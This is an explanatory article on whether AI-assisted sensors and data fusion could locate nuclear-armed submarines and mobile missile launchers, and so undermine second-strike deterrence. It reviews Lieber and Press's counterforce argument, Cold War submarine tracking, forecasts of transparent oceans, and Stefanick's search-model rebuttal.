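# Does AI-enabled detection of submarines and mobile missiles threaten nuclear second-strike forces?

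## What second-strike forces are and how they survive an attack

A second-strike force is the part of a country's nuclear arsenal that would survive a nuclear attack and could strike back. Nuclear deterrence between the major powers depends on these forces, because a government that expects devastating retaliation has little to gain by attacking first. Since the 1960s, the most dependable way to guarantee retaliation has been to hide some of the weapons, mainly in submarines and, in Russia and China, also on large trucks. Analysts now disagree about whether better sensors and artificial intelligence (AI) could find those weapons, and how much would change if they did.

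### First strikes, second strikes and MAD

A first strike is a nuclear attack on an opponent that has not yet fired its own nuclear weapons. A counterforce attack targets those weapons rather than the opponent's cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. It must remove the victim's second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. That ability depends on survivability, the share of a force that its owner can expect to have left after an attack. When two states both have a second-strike capability, each can destroy the other even if the other strikes first, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD).

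MAD limits what states can do to each other, even in disputes well short of nuclear war. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of the United States and Russia in an interview with the non-profit 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States can push Russia only so far, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation over issues it cares about enough. A state that could reliably disarm its rival would no longer face that limit.

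Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, listed three ways to achieve this. A state could destroy the rival's whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. Finding submarines and missile trucks helps with the first, but a state can combine the methods. *Fluid Foundations* (Mendenhall 2018), a history of attempts to see into the ocean, describes an American fear in the 1960s that accurate Soviet missiles would destroy most of the US force and Soviet missile defences would stop the rest. An attacker has to find practically every weapon unless its defences can stop the few it misses.

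### Hardening, numbers and concealment

Hardening means putting a missile where only a close hit will destroy it, usually in a reinforced underground silo. Because the silo is fixed and the enemy knows its location, its safety depends on how accurate the attacker's missiles are and how many warheads the attacker can spare. Both have changed in the attacker's favor. Mendenhall traces how surveillance aircraft, satellites and more accurate missiles exposed land-based forces during the Cold War. Missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads increased the danger. One such missile can threaten up to ten silos, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, their yearly survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

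States with silo-based missiles therefore have an incentive to adopt launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. Russia and the United States have kept missiles on high alert for decades for this reason. China is moving towards the same posture. Kristensen and Korda relay US Defense Department claims that Chinese satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. Launch on warning keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but leaders must decide whether to fire based on a few minutes of sensor data.

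Having more missiles helps a force survive because an attacker needs more warheads to destroy them. Having several kinds of weapon also helps because each requires a different kind of attack, which is part of the case for the American "triad" of silos, submarines and bombers. Even empty silos help if the attacker cannot tell them from full ones, and since 1960 the US Air Force has considered several "shell game" schemes for moving missiles among a larger number of silos. But as Mendenhall observes, even thousands of weapons do not assure retaliation if an enemy can locate and destroy them all at once.

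The remaining way to protect these forces is to hide them. In 1966 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, commissioned a study called STRAT-X to work out how American missiles could best survive a first strike. It surveyed 124 proposals, including missiles on trucks, railcars, canal barges and the seabed. Only two were sea-based, and the one the government eventually built was the Navy's long-range submarine missile, which became Trident. The government chose it because submarines are hard to detect underwater. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and sound, the only signal that travels far in it, bends and scatters as it meets the sea floor and layers of water at different temperatures. A ballistic missile submarine (SSBN), a nuclear-powered boat carrying long-range nuclear missiles, can stay submerged for months.

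A longer-range missile gives its submarine more water to hide in. The short range of early Polaris missiles confined American submarines to limited patrol areas. China's older JL-2 could not reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judges that its successor, the JL-3, may reach even the east coast from there, so Chinese submarines could stay in a bastion, a defended sea area near home.

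Mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry, hide and fire ballistic missiles, lack the cover that the sea gives submarines. They rely on movement and on hiding under netting and bridges or in tunnels.

Unlike the other two protections, concealment stops working once the enemy finds the weapon. A silo is still a hard target after it has been found, but a submarine or a missile truck is a fairly soft one, and a single submarine may carry a good part of the national arsenal. Mendenhall allows that the ocean could stop hiding submarines either gradually or suddenly.

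### Which states depend on which weapons

The table gives figures for January 2026. They come from Kristensen and Korda, except for the split of Russia's missiles between silos and vehicles, which comes from *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Warhead totals include weapons in storage but not retired ones.

| State | Warheads | Missile submarines | Land-based missile launchers | Long-range or nuclear-assigned aircraft |
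|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 13 | 198 mobile, 126 in silos | 60 |
| United States | 3,700 | 14 | 400, all in silos | 65 |
| China | 620 | 6 | 432 mobile, 343 in silos | 20 |
| France | 290 | 4 | none | 50 |
| Britain | 225 | 4 | none | none |
| India | 190 | 3 | 88 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none | 126 | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | 5 (diesel-electric, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles) | 50 | 50 |
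| North Korea | 60 | none | number uncertain | none listed |

For Russia and the United States, the table counts only long-range launchers and aircraft, but the warhead totals also include about 1,800 Russian and 200 American warheads for shorter-range and defensive weapons. The Chinese row includes about 300 intermediate-range DF-26 launchers, which can fire conventional or nuclear missiles; Kristensen and Korda assume that a third of them have a nuclear role. The row also counts silos that may still be empty. China has 320 silos of the type in its three new missile fields, and the US Defense Department said in 2025 that more than 100 of the new silos held missiles.

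The United States, Britain and France have no mobile land-based missiles, so the hidden part of each country's nuclear force is at sea. Winter-Levy says the United States has no such missiles because voters would not tolerate nuclear weapons being driven past their houses. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines, though it plans to buy 12 aircraft for NATO's nuclear mission. Submarines also carry 240 of France's 290 warheads and around 970 of the 1,770 warheads that the United States has deployed.

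China relies more on road-mobile missiles than on submarines. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, its mobile launchers account for about 288 warheads and its submarines for 72. Russia has many warheads on both. A breakthrough in detecting mobile launchers would therefore hurt Russia and China but not the Western powers, while a breakthrough in detecting submarines would hurt every country that has them, Britain most.

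Counting every submarine overstates a force's ability to survive an attack, because some are always in port, where an attacker knows where to aim. Britain keeps one SSBN at sea, with about 40 warheads. India may occasionally send out one, with about 12. The United States has 14, but two are usually in long-term maintenance and one or two more are in a shorter refit. In some cases, an attacker would therefore have to find very few submarines, though it would have to search a large area of ocean.

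In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) believe that China stores nearly all of its warheads apart from its missiles. The warheads may be harder or easier to attack than the launchers, depending on how much warning China has. A launcher that has not yet collected its warhead cannot retaliate with it, however well hidden it is.

These numbers are all estimates, and some are very uncertain. China has never published the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues work from satellite photographs, parade footage and official statements, and can reach the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos. Forecasts have been even less reliable. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon put the total in the low 200s. The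 arsenal has grown since then. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) says that it has more than doubled since 2019, and interprets Chinese sources as tying its size to whichever country the leadership regards as the main adversary. New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed forces, expired in February 2026.

### From detection to destruction

To destroy a hidden weapon, an attacker must complete five steps in order. The first is to detect a possible target, perhaps from a faint tone on an underwater microphone or a bright patch on a radar image. The second is to identify it, which for a missile submarine means distinguishing it from trawlers and from the smaller submarines that hunt ships. The third is to locate it, which requires more information, since a microphone may give a direction without a distance. The fourth is to track it, keeping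 its position up to date until a weapon can arrive. The last is to destroy it, which requires a weapon within reach and an order to use it.

Detecting a submarine or mobile missile launcher does not threaten it if nothing follows, because it can move away. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that the imaging company Planet had 21 satellites that could together photograph a given spot about six times a day, a revisit time of four hours. If a mobile launcher averaged 40 kilometres an hour, an illustrative speed, it could be anywhere within 160 kilometres by the next photograph. That is a circle of about 80,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Austria. Planet's planned 30 photographs a day would cut the interval to 48 minutes and the circle to about 3,200 square kilometres, one twenty-fifth of the original area, because the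 area grows with the square of the time between photographs.

Real launchers can only use passable ground, which shrinks the area further. But a long-range missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and by then this launcher could be 20 kilometres from where it stood when the attacker fired. The attacker therefore needs a way to redirect the missile in flight, or enough warheads to cover the area the launcher could have reached.

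The attacker also has to complete every step in the chain against every target at nearly the same moment. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Kristensen and Korda's average of four or five warheads on each of 20 missiles gives a more typical American load of 80 to 100, which is still more than North Korea's entire arsenal. If one submarine escapes, the strike has probably failed. The defender can interfere at every step with jamming or decoys, and any doubt at one step carries over into the next.

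### What "AI" refers to in this debate

People who say that AI will or will not expose hidden forces often have different technologies in mind. Three of them matter here. (AI inside nuclear command systems is a separate issue. Kristensen and Korda assume that it mostly handles maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring at present.)

One is machine learning applied to the output of a single sensor. Its usual form is a trained classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as "launcher" and "no launcher". Engineers train it on thousands of examples that people have labelled, rather than writing rules by hand. They turn each example into numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph or the loudness of every pitch in a stretch of sound, and the program combines these numbers into a score using a large set of adjustable weights. The scores are useless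 at first, but after each batch of examples a training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the scores more accurate. After enough rounds, the program gives high scores to launchers in photographs it was not trained on. Deep neural networks, which Fetter and Sankaran identify as the basis of modern machine learning, do this in many layers, and became practical once graphics processors could run the arithmetic in parallel.

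The weak point of AI detection is its training examples. A classifier learns to identify launchers only from whatever features distinguish the labelled launchers in its training data from everything else. China first showed its DF-61 launcher at a Beijing parade in September 2025, but photographs from a parade are poor training data for finding the same vehicle by satellite radar when it is under netting in a wood. Submarines are harder still, because the hunter wants recordings of the newest boats on patrol, and their owners spend heavily to prevent anyone from making them.

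When launchers are rare, even a good classifier can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. For illustration, a program might search a million image tiles, 100 of which show a launcher. If it detects 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the empty tiles, it returns 99 launchers and about 10,000 false alarms. Requiring a higher score before the program flags a tile reduces the false alarms but also misses more launchers.

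Data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where, partly addresses that problem. For submarines, Winter-Levy mentions sonar, detectors that sense how a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and synthetic aperture radar, a kind of radar imaging that works at night and through cloud and might pick up a wake on the surface. Suppose the chance that a submarine is in a certain patch of sea is one in a thousand, and each sensor is 20 times more likely to report something when a submarine is there than when it is not. One report raises the chance to about 2 per cent, two raise it to 29 per cent, and three to 89 per cent. These figures assume that the sensors' errors are independent. If one storm can cause false reports from all three, the second and third reports add much less. The software also has to work out whether reports from different hours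 and places concern the same object, and with many contacts at sea this can be harder than combining the probabilities.

The remaining sense is general AI that speeds up military research itself. Such systems could design a better sensor or find a physical signature that nobody has thought to look for. Winter-Levy rightly separates this from AI that improves what navies already do. Tests of today's sonar are good evidence about the next sonar classifier but very weak evidence about an instrument that does not exist yet. AI-driven research could also help the side that is hiding. Fetter and Sankaran expect emerging technologies to offer new means of deception and sturdier communications as well as better surveillance. A discovery cannot be used to find submarines until someone has built the equipment and put it to sea, so much depends on whether the other side has time to respond before then.

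## The view that nuclear forces can no longer hide

The American political scientists Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College make the best-known case that concealment is failing. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), they argue that a major power's second-strike capability depends on a contest between forces that hide and forces that search, which either side can lose. Nuclear deterrence is therefore "neither automatic nor permanent" in their view, whereas many strategists treat second-strike capability as fixed. They think the hiders have been losing ground since the 1980s.

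### How accuracy undercut hardening

Their argument begins with silos, where the change is easiest to calculate. *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), a shorter version written for physicists, estimates that the best American land-based warhead of 1985 had a 54 per cent chance of destroying a Soviet silo, while a submarine-launched warhead had less than a 10 per cent chance. If an attacker aimed two of the land-based warheads at each of 200 silos, both would fail about 21 per cent of the time (0.46 × 0.46), leaving about 42 silos able to fire.

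Guidance then improved. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives a typical miss distance of 183 metres for the most advanced American missile in the mid-1980s, and 90 to 120 metres for American missiles generally by 2010. A newer fuse also helps by measuring whether the warhead is about to fall short or long and adjusting the height of the explosion to compensate. In their 2018 article, Lieber and Press put the chance of destroying a silo at roughly 75 per cent for a land-based warhead and 80 per cent for the best submarine warhead. Their 2017 policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, gives about 90 per cent for a submarine warhead, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on assumptions.

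More accurate missiles also remove a limit on how many warheads an attacker can aim at one silo. The first explosion can destroy a second warhead that arrives within three to five seconds, and after six to eight seconds its dust cloud can destroy any warhead that flies through it. Planners call this fratricide, and it limited attackers to about two warheads per target. But the dust protects a silo only if the first warhead exploded nearby without destroying it. Warheads that reach the target area now almost always hit, and missiles that break down on the way raise no dust there. An attacker can therefore send a third or fourth warhead, or hold missiles in reserve and reassign them within minutes to replace those that failed.

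In Lieber and Press's model, these changes together reduce the number of surviving silos from 42 to none. If only the odds per warhead improved, about 12 silos would survive an attack with two warheads per silo, each with a 75 per cent chance of destroying its target. Lieber and Press present the result as a measure of the trend in technology. The model leaves out launch on warning, the quality of the attacker's intelligence and the skill of the attacking forces.

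Better accuracy could also make a leader more willing to order such a strike. A warhead's radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the miss distance lets an attacker use a warhead one-eighth as powerful. Press estimates that the miss distance of American missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985, which would allow a warhead about one sixty-fourth as powerful. Smaller warheads that explode in the air would produce little fallout and kill far fewer civilians, and he thinks conventional attacks could lower inhibitions further.

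### How sensors undercut concealment

Once silos are exposed, a force has to rely more on hiding. Lieber and Press think this protection is weakening too, because sensors now operate from more kinds of platform, detect more kinds of signal, observe for longer, produce sharper images and send data back faster. The first American reconnaissance satellites could make out objects about 25 feet across, and nobody could see the pictures until a satellite had finished its roll of film and dropped it to earth. Commercial satellites now show objects a foot across, and drones send back pictures almost at once. For moving targets, longer observation matters most, because a drone that circles for hours can follow launchers that a passing plane could only count.

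Lieber and Press can quantify far less of their argument about concealment than of their argument about hardening. Their worked example models satellite and drone coverage of North Korea's roads, but Ludvik (2017), in a review of the original article, points out that they concede in a footnote that the result cannot be applied directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Ludvik also notes that secrecy forces them to rely on Cold War data for submarines, which can show how vulnerable submarines were then but not how vulnerable they are today. Lieber and Press are more cautious about concealment too. They write that hardening "has been negated" but only that concealment is "under great duress", and they call finding mobile forces a major challenge.

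Lieber and Press also argue that smaller arsenals are easier to destroy because they give an attacker fewer targets. A treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons does not limit the conventional missiles, drones and submarine-hunting forces that could help to attack the ones that remain. For these reasons, they oppose further reductions and want the United States to improve its counterforce weapons. They think rich countries can keep their second-strike forces safe at considerable cost and effort, but poorer countries with small arsenals and a powerful enemy will struggle.

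This claim is milder than their original one. In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, the physicist Frank von Hippel recalls that in 2006 they declared that Russia's leaders could no longer count on a survivable deterrent. He suggests that they grew more cautious because Russia had begun to keep more of its missile submarines at sea and more of its mobile missiles in the field, and because both Russia and China were modernising their nuclear forces. If he is right, the episode supports their view that hiding and finding these forces is a contest, but it is also evidence against the idea that the advantage shifts in only one direction.

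### What AI adds to the argument

Machine learning plays a small part in the 2017 argument and a larger one in Press's 2023 restatement. He writes that AI already helps analysts sort raw intelligence and pick out concealed and moving targets from background noise. He grants that early algorithms were easy to fool. But machine learning is suited to finding faint patterns in noise, and he expects it to improve as processors get faster and engineers train it on more recordings of submarines and missile launchers. He gives no detection rates and does not address the shortage of recordings of the newest submarines.

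Press's better argument is about how to judge the evidence. He says critics tend to consider one new sensor at a time, usually an early version, and show that it cannot find a submarine. Navies instead study an opponent's habits for years in peacetime, place several kinds of sensor where its submarines have to pass, and practise following them. Press does not think any single technology will transform the contest, and he would judge the whole system together. This is a sound objection to dismissing sensors one by one, but it also makes his own claim hard to refute, because a sceptic may always have left out some combination of sensors.

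Press also considers missile defence. New American naval radars are 35 times more sensitive than their predecessors, so a few ships can protect a far larger area. He expects such defences to "mop up" a handful of surviving missiles.

He worries about submarines because a breakthrough in detection could turn the safest part of an arsenal into the most exposed, and its owner might not find out. He would therefore spread the risk across submarines, mobile missiles and hardened sites. He thinks a country can still build a robust deterrent this way without adopting launch on warning.

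### What the United States could find during the Cold War

The historical evidence for this view comes mainly from *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), which uses declassified documents and memoirs to study how American intelligence hunted Soviet nuclear forces. American intelligence had questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, and spy planes had photographed many Soviet bomber bases. Yet in the 1950s most analysts at RAND, the research institute where much early thinking about nuclear war took place, assumed that the United States did not know where even these fixed bases were. Andrew Marshall, one of the few at RAND who knew otherwise, complained in 1960 that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences.

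Submarines were supposed to be hard to find, but the missiles on early Soviet ballistic missile submarines had a short range, so boats from the western bases had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of microphones on the seabed. SOSUS made use of a layer of the ocean where sound travels slowest, between the warm water near the surface and the high-pressure water far below. Sound bends towards this layer, so a noise that enters it can travel hundreds of miles and stay clear enough to detect.

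SOSUS could locate a Soviet submarine only roughly, so aircraft and American attack submarines used it to narrow their search. An attack submarine then picked up the Soviet boat on passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, and followed it, sometimes for its whole patrol. If the attack submarine lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the boat again. Trailing was so close and so common that American submarines collided with the boats they were following at least three times in 1970 alone.

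In the 1970s the Soviet Union built the Delta class, whose missiles could reach the United States from near home. These boats stayed in bastions, where the water was too shallow for the long-distance sound channel. The US Navy responded by towing long lines of microphones closer to the bastions and developing temporary listening networks that could be laid quickly. It also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later recalled knowing where each Soviet submarine was, in port or at sea, and feeling able to do "something quite serious to the Soviet SSBN force on very short notice".

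Lieber and Press draw on this history when they write that in some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Long and Green themselves are more guarded, concluding that many in the Navy felt confident of targeting "a substantial portion" of the force. Jeremiah's recollection goes further, but it is one commander's account, and most of what intercepted communications contributed is still classified. The record still shows that a superpower's submarines were at times far less safe than civilian experts believed. It is weaker evidence about submarines today, because tracking in the 1970s depended on noisy boats and a narrow exit to the ocean. China may still be in a similar position. *China's deep difficulty*, a commentary in The Strategist, judges that China's relatively noisy submarines face a similar risk from American ones.

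The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. The Soviet Union deployed its road-mobile SS-25 in 1985, and in July of that year the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. Long and Green explain that radio signals seemed a promising way to find them because a launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply truck and guards, and the crews have to talk to each other and to headquarters. By comparing when and where several satellites received a signal, analysts could place its source within an area several kilometres wide. If they could also break the code, they might learn that a convoy was at "Location XYZ", and after months of watching they would know which clearing that was.

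Planners would then have covered the area with warheads before the convoy could leave. An Air Force analysis in 1988 found a way to retarget ten missiles in just under 12 minutes. The government also paid for a large stealth drone to circle over Soviet territory and keep the launchers in view, but the Cold War ended before it was ready.

How well any of this worked is still secret. Censors have blacked out two whole pages on mobile missiles in the National Security Agency's own history. A Russian officer credits American intercepts with locating the rail-mobile SS-24, but cites only the Western press. According to the agency's history, the programme aimed to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force. If the force had, for example, 200 launchers, meeting that target could leave 50 to 100. That would have reduced the damage from retaliation but not prevented it. Long and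 Green take no position on whether the United States could ever have disarmed the Soviet Union.

Long and Green address the usual counter-example, the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. They point out that the United States had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand and was dropping conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to their targets than nuclear warheads. The Iraqis also sent orders by landline and courier, so there was little radio traffic to intercept. This also supports the other side, because it shows that a missile force can operate without much radio traffic. Long and Green reply that a nuclear power would find couriers too slow and would hesitate to let individual crews decide when to fire. That seems right for a force meant to retaliate within minutes, but less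 so if the country is willing to wait until the next day.

### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

Two forecasts go further than Lieber and Press and give dates. The more detailed is *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University report by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues. It puts the probability that the oceans will become transparent by the 2050s at 80 per cent, meaning that sensors could detect large unusual objects in the water, such as submarines.

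They reached the number by combining their own judgements. At a two-day workshop in May 2019 they chose ten issues that would affect the answer, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors, computing and the ways submarines avoid detection. Each issue had two possible outcomes, each starting at 50 per cent. The team then judged how strongly one issue would influence another. They generally gave 90 per cent to fields that had advanced quickly, such as computing, and 75 per cent to fields that had advanced steadily, such as batteries. Next they rated the reliability of 16 publications and stated how likely each made a given outcome. Intelfuze, a program built for intelligence analysts, combined all this into a single probability and a measure of its certainty.

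Bradbury and colleagues also ran the model with some factors removed. If efforts to avoid detection make no difference, the probability rises from 80 to 88 per cent. For a country without the West's favourable geography, it falls to 71 per cent, and with both changes it is 83 per cent. Because the submarines' countermeasures lower the probability by only eight points, they conclude that the task of staying hidden "may be insuperable".

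That conclusion largely reflects the team's own inputs. The last stage of the model gives a weight of 90 per cent to each of two influences that increase transparency, and 75 per cent to countermeasures, which reduce it. Of the 29 opinions the team drew from the 16 publications, 23 rate an outcome that favours detection at 90 per cent. Two think-tank reports supply 13 of the 29. The claim that new sensors will be able to detect the next generation of quiet submarines has six sources, one of which is a study that detected sharks from traces of their DNA in seawater.

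An exercise like this can still be useful because it records what a group of scientists believed in 2019 and why, and a sceptic can change any one judgement and see how much the answer changes. But it cannot be more reliable than the opinions that went into it. Bradbury and colleagues partly acknowledge this, describing all such assessments as subjective beliefs and preferring words like "likely" to figures to avoid false precision. Another expert could easily start from different judgements. The report's foreword mentions that the naval historian Norman Friedman, writing for the same project a year earlier, expected missile submarines to become less vulnerable. And even if sensors could detect submarines, an attacker would still have to track every SSBN at once and sink them all.

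David Stupples, a professor of electronic and radio engineering at City St George's, University of London, expects the change much sooner. In a 2025 article he wrote that by the 2030s the oceans may be as transparent to sensors as the skies became to radar in the twentieth century. He imagines hundreds of cheap unmanned boats carrying sonar and magnetic sensors, satellites that flag odd patterns on the sea surface, and internet cables that also serve as microphones. In his account, AI makes these work as one system. It would combine signals too weak to mean much separately, monitor continuously, and learn enough about how submarines behave to predict where they will go.

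Stupples calls this vision "technically ambitious" for now because the ocean distorts signals and confuses algorithms, and he expects submarines to respond with quieter engines and decoys. Most of what he describes has not happened yet. His clearest example is the US Navy's unmanned ship *Sea Hunter*, which has followed a diesel-electric submarine for long periods without human help, but following a submarine is easier than finding one in the open ocean. His evidence falls well short of supporting his closing claim that the submarine "will no longer move unseen".

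### The exchange with the critics

Physicists objected to Lieber and Press's article as soon as the short version appeared. Saperstein, of Wayne State University, wrote in 2018 that it did not establish a serious threat to missiles on submarines. In the same exchange, Carr and MacDonald of MIT argued that only Russia and the United States kept a significant share of their weapons in silos, so the well-supported half of the argument, on silos, mattered little. They also said that the half about sensors listed only trends that favoured the seeker, without comparing them with what the hider could do in response.

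Lieber and Press answered the point about silos well. Many countries keep aircraft and mobile missiles in hardened shelters and run their arsenals from hardened command posts, and accurate missiles threaten those too. They conceded that countermeasures can work and that rich countries will therefore find it easier to protect their forces. But they added that a missile crew now has to time its moves around radar satellites and worry about sensors hidden by the road, which it didn't have to do a few decades ago. This shows that hiding takes more work than it used to, but it isn't the comparison that Carr and MacDonald asked for.

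They replied to Saperstein that the United States had trailed Soviet submarines before, and that the American submarines now under construction will have to evade whatever sensors Russia and China develop over the next 30 to 40 years.

In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) raised the same objection in a form that historical evidence cannot rebut. Lieber and Press, they argue, noticed that better listening and data processing had helped to find Soviet submarines, and assumed that further improvements would help again. That assumption presupposes the conclusion and ignores physical limits. A serious assessment would start from the greatest distance at which a hunter can hear an American SSBN, which neither Lieber and Press nor their most comprehensive source tries to calculate. The submarines' true noise level is secret, but Snyder and Pelopidas cite a 1980s estimate of 90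 to 110 decibels for the Ohio class, which still carries all of America's submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

They are right to insist on a figure for detection range, because the area a sensor covers grows with the square of its range. For example, a microphone that can hear a submarine 100 kilometres away covers about 31,000 square kilometres, so about 320 could watch ten million square kilometres of ocean. At a range of 10 kilometres, it would take about 32,000. The 2018 reply to Saperstein does not give a range, and past success against louder Soviet submarines is not a substitute for one.

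The objection, however, concerns only American submarines, which Lieber and Press already place among the forces most likely to survive. Even if everything in the letter is correct, Chinese submarines or North Korean launchers could still be vulnerable.

Press's 2023 chapter gives the best available defence for not providing a calculation. He argues that nobody outside a few Pentagon offices can measure the balance precisely, and that even Russia and China are probably unsure how safe their own forces are. He may well be right, but if outsiders cannot tell where the balance stands, they should be cautious about his claim that they can see which way it is moving. However, the physics of detection is mostly public, so researchers can check individual technologies against it. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, did this for AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics,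 and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that this improvement is evolutionary.

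## The view that submarines and mobile missiles will stay hard to find

Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025) makes the fullest recent case that submarines will stay hard to find. Tom Stefanick, a Brookings Institution fellow who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He accepts that sensors, underwater drones and algorithms are improving, but he thinks a defender can disrupt a search for submarines at every stage. He also thinks new technology will protect a country's own submarines sooner and more cheaply than it will threaten a distant rival's. Carr and MacDonald had asked Lieber and Press to compare the two sides in this way.

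### Disrupting the search

Suppose an attack submarine detects everything within a fixed distance and searches an area in parallel strips. One full sweep will find a stationary target. A moving target can enter a strip that the attack submarine has already searched, so the chance of finding it never quite reaches 100 per cent. If a full sweep takes time T, the chance of detection after time t is 1 − e^(−t/T). Reaching 95 per cent takes about three times as long as a full sweep, and reaching 99 per cent takes more than four times as long.

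Stefanick applies this to an American campaign against five missile submarines in a bastion of three million square kilometres, the round figure he uses for both Russian and Chinese waters. Ten American attack submarines search at 10 kilometres an hour, and each detects every target within 10 kilometres. He assumes, in the Americans' favour, that they know which fifth of the bastion each missile submarine is in, get no false alarms and face no interference. Searching the whole bastion once takes them 63 days. After 60 days of hunting moving boats, they have about a 10 per cent chance of having found all five and a 28 per cent chance of having found only one or two. After 180 days, their chance of having found all five is 77 per cent.

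Even these odds overstate an attacker's chance of carrying out a disarming strike, because a hunter that finds its target in the first week must follow it until the other hunters find theirs.

The result depends heavily on the assumed detection range of 10 kilometres. Search time is inversely proportional to detection range, so cutting the search from 180 days to a week would require each hunter to detect submarines about 260 kilometres away. Stefanick based his figure on a Chinese naval study of American sonar near the Miyako Strait, one of the exits from the East China Sea to the Pacific. The study estimated that a line of microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49. Ten kilometres is therefore a fair assumption for submarines that patrol slowly, and perhaps generous to the hunters.

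A hunter that finds a submarine may also lose it again. Passive sonar does not reliably measure distance, so the follower has to estimate it by manoeuvring and comparing the target's direction from different positions. That works if the follower is both quieter and faster than its target, as American submarines were in the Cold War. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such a large advantage over Russia or China. Modern submarines detect each other so poorly that they sometimes collide, as the British *Vanguard* and the French *Le Triomphant*, both missile submarines, did in the Atlantic in 2009.

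If the attacker relies on many scattered sensors instead of trailing each submarine, one false alarm might fit the tracks of several submarines, and several false alarms in a row can look like a submarine that does not exist. If false alarms are dense enough, a tracking program can fail even with unlimited computing power. AI therefore helps only if it makes individual sensor reports more reliable, which the defender can counter with jamming and decoys.

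### Open ocean and bastions

Geography makes these problems far worse for some hunters than for others. Cote writes in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

American missile submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, and they patrol largely without escorts. If the area in Stefanick's example were ten times larger, the 180-day search would take about five years, and the submarines would have returned to port and gone back out many times. Stefanick considers American submarines at sea "essentially invulnerable".

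Russia and China can't rely on distance in the same way. Stefanick judges that their submarines are easier for American boats to detect, and their ports lie close to American allies that can watch the exits. Both countries therefore keep their missile submarines near home. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas in the north and the Sea of Okhotsk in the Pacific. China probably uses the South China Sea, the Yellow Sea, the shallow Bohai Gulf and parts of the East China Sea.

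An American attack submarine searching for missile submarines in a bastion is itself hunted. It has to stay silent, so it cannot use active sonar, which sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. The defender can use active sonar freely, and can place silent receivers away from the transmitter so that the intruder cannot tell where the receivers are. Russian and Chinese aircraft and ships can join the search, protected by air defences on land.

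The longer an intruder searches, the more likely it is to pass one of these sensors. Stefanick treats this as a race between two random searches, in which the defender can improve its chances by adding sensors. If, for example, the defender finds intruders at three times the rate at which intruders find missile submarines, the defender finds the intruder first three times out of four. An intruder that finds a missile submarine first is still in danger, because the submarine can follow a planned route that leads the intruder within range of friendly sensors. Cold War analysts called this "delousing".

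Russia and China are both building undersea surveillance systems. Russia has been developing a seabed sonar system called Harmony, and in 2017 Chinese state media announced spending of more than two billion renminbi, about $300 million, on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a planned network of five layers, from the seabed to space. Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, thinks mines may be the most effective way to keep American submarines out.

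Machine learning may also favour the defender in its home waters. A fixed sensor there records the local background noise continuously, and the defender knows where its own ships were, so it can label the recordings. A visiting submarine collects much less training data. Stefanick adds that published neural-network detectors still get worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and that nobody has published a comprehensive test of how well they perform when conditions change. The most successful detectors combine neural networks with ocean physics and conventional signal processing.

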